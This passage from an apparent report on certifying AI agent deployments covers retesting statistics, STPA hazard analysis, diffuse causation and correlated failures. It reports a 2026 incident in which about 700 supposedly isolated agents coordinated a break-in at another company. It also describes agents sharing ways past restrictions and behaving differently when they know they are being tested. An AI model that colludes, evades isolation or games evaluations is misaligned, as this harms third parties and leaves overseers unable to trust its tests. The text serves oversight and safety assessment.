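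A plan for agents could allow any new model version that passes the original tests, but the evidence would never build up across versions. Suppose a developer updates its agents every week and runs 3,000 trials each time without a failure. After a year it has 156,000 clean trials, which would put the failure rate of an unchanging system below about 1 in 52,000. But only the latest 3,000 trials cover the version now in use, and they put its failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Testing at fixed intervals is weaker still, because with weekly updates a quarterly test like AIUC-1's would examine about one version in thirteen.

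Carlucci and colleagues suggest supplementing one-off assessments with regular operating figures. These would include the time from an alert to an intervention, the amount of agent-written code per human reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the agents' permissions. An auditor would see the full figures, but the public would see only a summary because the details could help an attacker.

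Such figures would help with slow drift, in which a company makes many small changes that each look harmless. It might grant a few extra permissions, remove an alert that never seemed to find anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while the agents' output doubles. Aviation also has a rule for this, under which the FAA considers a change together with all the relevant earlier ones when deciding whether it is significant. But operating figures wouldn't reveal a rare and dangerous failure in a new model, so they can't replace retesting.

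An operator can meet the fixed-configuration condition if it keeps one model version, approves every tool and regularly resets or checks the agents' memory. This is easiest when the operator runs the model on its own servers. An operator that rents a model can do this only if the provider keeps old versions available long enough to test their replacements. If the provider changes the model without notice, the operator can't say which system the certificate covers.

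### Harm when every part works

FMEA starts from the ways each part can fail, so it is poor at finding harm that occurs when no part has failed. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that resolves calendar clashes. A user books a medical appointment at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues to explain, revealing that the appointment is for a sexually transmitted disease. The calendar and email tools both worked as intended. An analyst could add "reveals private details" to the worksheet as a failure of the agent, but would have to think of it first.

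System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is the best-known alternative. Nancy Leveson, the co-author of the experiment with 27 programs, developed it to find unsafe interactions as well as broken parts. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to systems trained by reinforcement learning, sets out its five steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent, which states of the system could lead to them, and where the system's boundary lies.
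2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part, and what feedback the controllers receive.
3. Go through every control action and ask how it could be unsafe.
4. Work out why each unsafe action might happen.
5. Write requirements that would prevent it.

The third step uses a standard list of four ways in which an action can be unsafe. For a command to stop an agent, they might be:

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
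|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | A reviewer sees the problem but has no authority to stop the agent |
| Someone takes it when it does harm | The agent stops halfway through moving a company's files |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent has already sent the payment |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The operator restarts the agent before correcting its memory |

Timing may be the most important of these for AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that actions with the wrong timing or duration could be especially hard to deal with, because people and AI systems can work at very different speeds. When Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to their coding agent, they found that one unsafe action was a stop command that came too late. The staff had made the right decision, but an approval procedure delayed it, or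 the alert had been waiting in a queue. The public documents specified a monitoring delay of 30 minutes. In that time, an agent that edited one file a minute would have changed 30 files without any component failing.

The few trials of STPA on AI agents so far are mostly paper exercises. Carlucci and colleagues had no operating data to check whether their hazards occur in practice. They also declined to rank the hazards, because any estimate of severity or likelihood would have seemed more precise than it was. They say different analysts would plausibly have drawn different diagrams and found different hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies the method to an AI tool for safety engineers and finds, for example, that the tool's governing rules could change between runs.

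Doshi and colleagues turned their analysis of the calendar agent into rules that software can enforce. One rule stops private details of an event from reaching anyone who isn't attending it. They then had a program search every possible sequence of steps, up to a fixed length, in a simplified model of the agent. The program quickly found leaks without the rules and found none with them. This is much stronger evidence than a test score, but it applies only to the simplified model and depends on somebody having correctly labelled which details are private.

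STPA's record on conventional systems is good but not overwhelming. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), participants who used STPA were on average 12 per cent more effective than those who used FMEA, but took 22 minutes longer. Sulaman, a computer scientist at Lund University, and his co-authors compared the two methods on the same collision-avoidance system for cars and got similar results from both. STPA's advantage may be larger for agents, which interact more, but nobody seems to have measured it. For now, it is sensible to use both methods and assume that the combined list still omits some failures.

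An authority could still assign a severity class to each result of STPA, because the analysis starts from losses and dangerous states of the whole system, which are similar to aviation's failure conditions.

### Harm with no decisive step

Even after an accident, it may be impossible to say where the failure began. Reid and colleagues give three reasons. The records may be incomplete, they may be complete but too complicated for anyone to identify the decisive step, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. They call the third case *diffuse causation*.

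Suppose a bank's 20 agents share an allowance of 10,000 identity checks a day. Each agent has a good reason to run 600 checks, 12,000 in total. The allowance runs out in the afternoon, and the bank can't screen its evening payments. An investigator might test whether each agent caused the problem by imagining the day without it. Removing any one agent still leaves 11,400 checks, so by this test no single agent is the cause. The bank would have had to remove four agents to stay within the allowance.

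This kind of failure could be common where agents share a limited resource. Reid and colleagues describe simulations in which groups of language models shared a resource such as a fishery or pasture. In most rounds the models used it up quickly, although they could have chosen a sustainable strategy.

A scheme that classifies failures by origin, as MAST does, cannot classify the bank's failure properly, because assigning it to one agent would be arbitrary and assigning it to all 20 would count it 20 times. Classifying by outcome still works, because "the bank cannot screen payments" is a failure condition with a severity, a speed and a reach, whatever caused it. The safeguard can also act on the outcome, for instance by reserving 2,000 checks for evening payments.

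The bank can no longer calculate how often the failure will happen from its agents' individual failure rates, since none of them failed. It would have to measure total use with all the agents running. Responsibility is also harder to assign. Inside one company, the certificate holder can answer for the whole group. If the 20 agents belonged to 20 companies, each company could show that it had behaved reasonably, so the shared rules would have to specify in advance who pays.

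A list of failures can be complete enough when agents have a small, fixed set of actions and someone has set limits on the important totals. The calendar agent has three tools, so an analyst checking each one against STPA's four kinds of unsafe action has only 12 questions to answer. Doshi and colleagues argue that narrow agents are easier to secure for much the same reason. An agent with a web browser and a command line can do too many things for anyone to check them all. Its operator would have to rely on limits that hold whatever the agent does, such as a cap on spending.

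### When agents act together

Most of the failures in this classification involve no planning. A crack doesn't grow faster in the places that inspectors skip, and a failed sensor doesn't coordinate with a second one. Calculations of reach often rely on this by treating each part's failure as independent unless parts have a known shared cause of failure or damage can spread between them.

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined a break-in at another company, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that only one or two agents were previously believed to be involved. That estimate of reach was too low by a factor of at least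 350.

Assuming independence can produce such an error. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1 per cent chance of getting past some restriction. If they act independently, about 10 will succeed, and the number will almost never exceed 25. If the first to succeed tells the rest how, all 1,000 may get past. A tester who examined the agents one at a time would measure 1 per cent in both cases, however many they tested. A containment test that plants a single error has the same weakness, because a planted error doesn't switch to a second route when the first is blocked.

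The safest approach is to stop assuming that agents act independently. An analyst can add up the permissions of all the agents that might affect one another, as the Department of Energy adds up the plutonium in rooms that one fire could reach. For the hospital group, this would raise the number of patients exposed in two days from 60 to 1,200, because agents acting together could alter every prescription.

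This would put almost every large deployment in the strictest class, but a deployment in that class can still pass. The hospital group, for example, could rely on a separate dose-checking program that the agents could not change. The operator could also divide the agents into groups with separate servers, passwords and memories, and claim a smaller reach for each group. It would have to show that the separation works, since the agents in the July incident were also supposed to be isolated.

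Blocking messages may not be enough to prevent coordination. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms, which were not language models. In markets with two or three sellers, profit margins rose by about 36 per cent, although the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. They could, however, respond to one another's prices. Agents that share a market, a document or a calendar could do the same, so an analyst should count anything that one agent can change and another can observe as a possible connection.

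Test results are also less reliable if agents can tell when they are being tested, because the 3/n formula assumes that an agent behaves the same way in a trial as at work. Reid and colleagues suggest comparing how agents behave when told they are under evaluation with how they behave when told that the work is real or that nobody is monitoring them. A difference would be a good reason to refuse a certificate. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the agents may not have believed what the testers told them.

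If all of an operator's agents together could do only tolerable harm, or if a safeguard that none of them can alter keeps the harm within a stated limit, the operator doesn't need to assume that they won't coordinate. A few invoice agents that share a $5,000 account easily meet this standard. Thousands of agents with broad access to a company's computers probably don't, even if each one has been tested individually.
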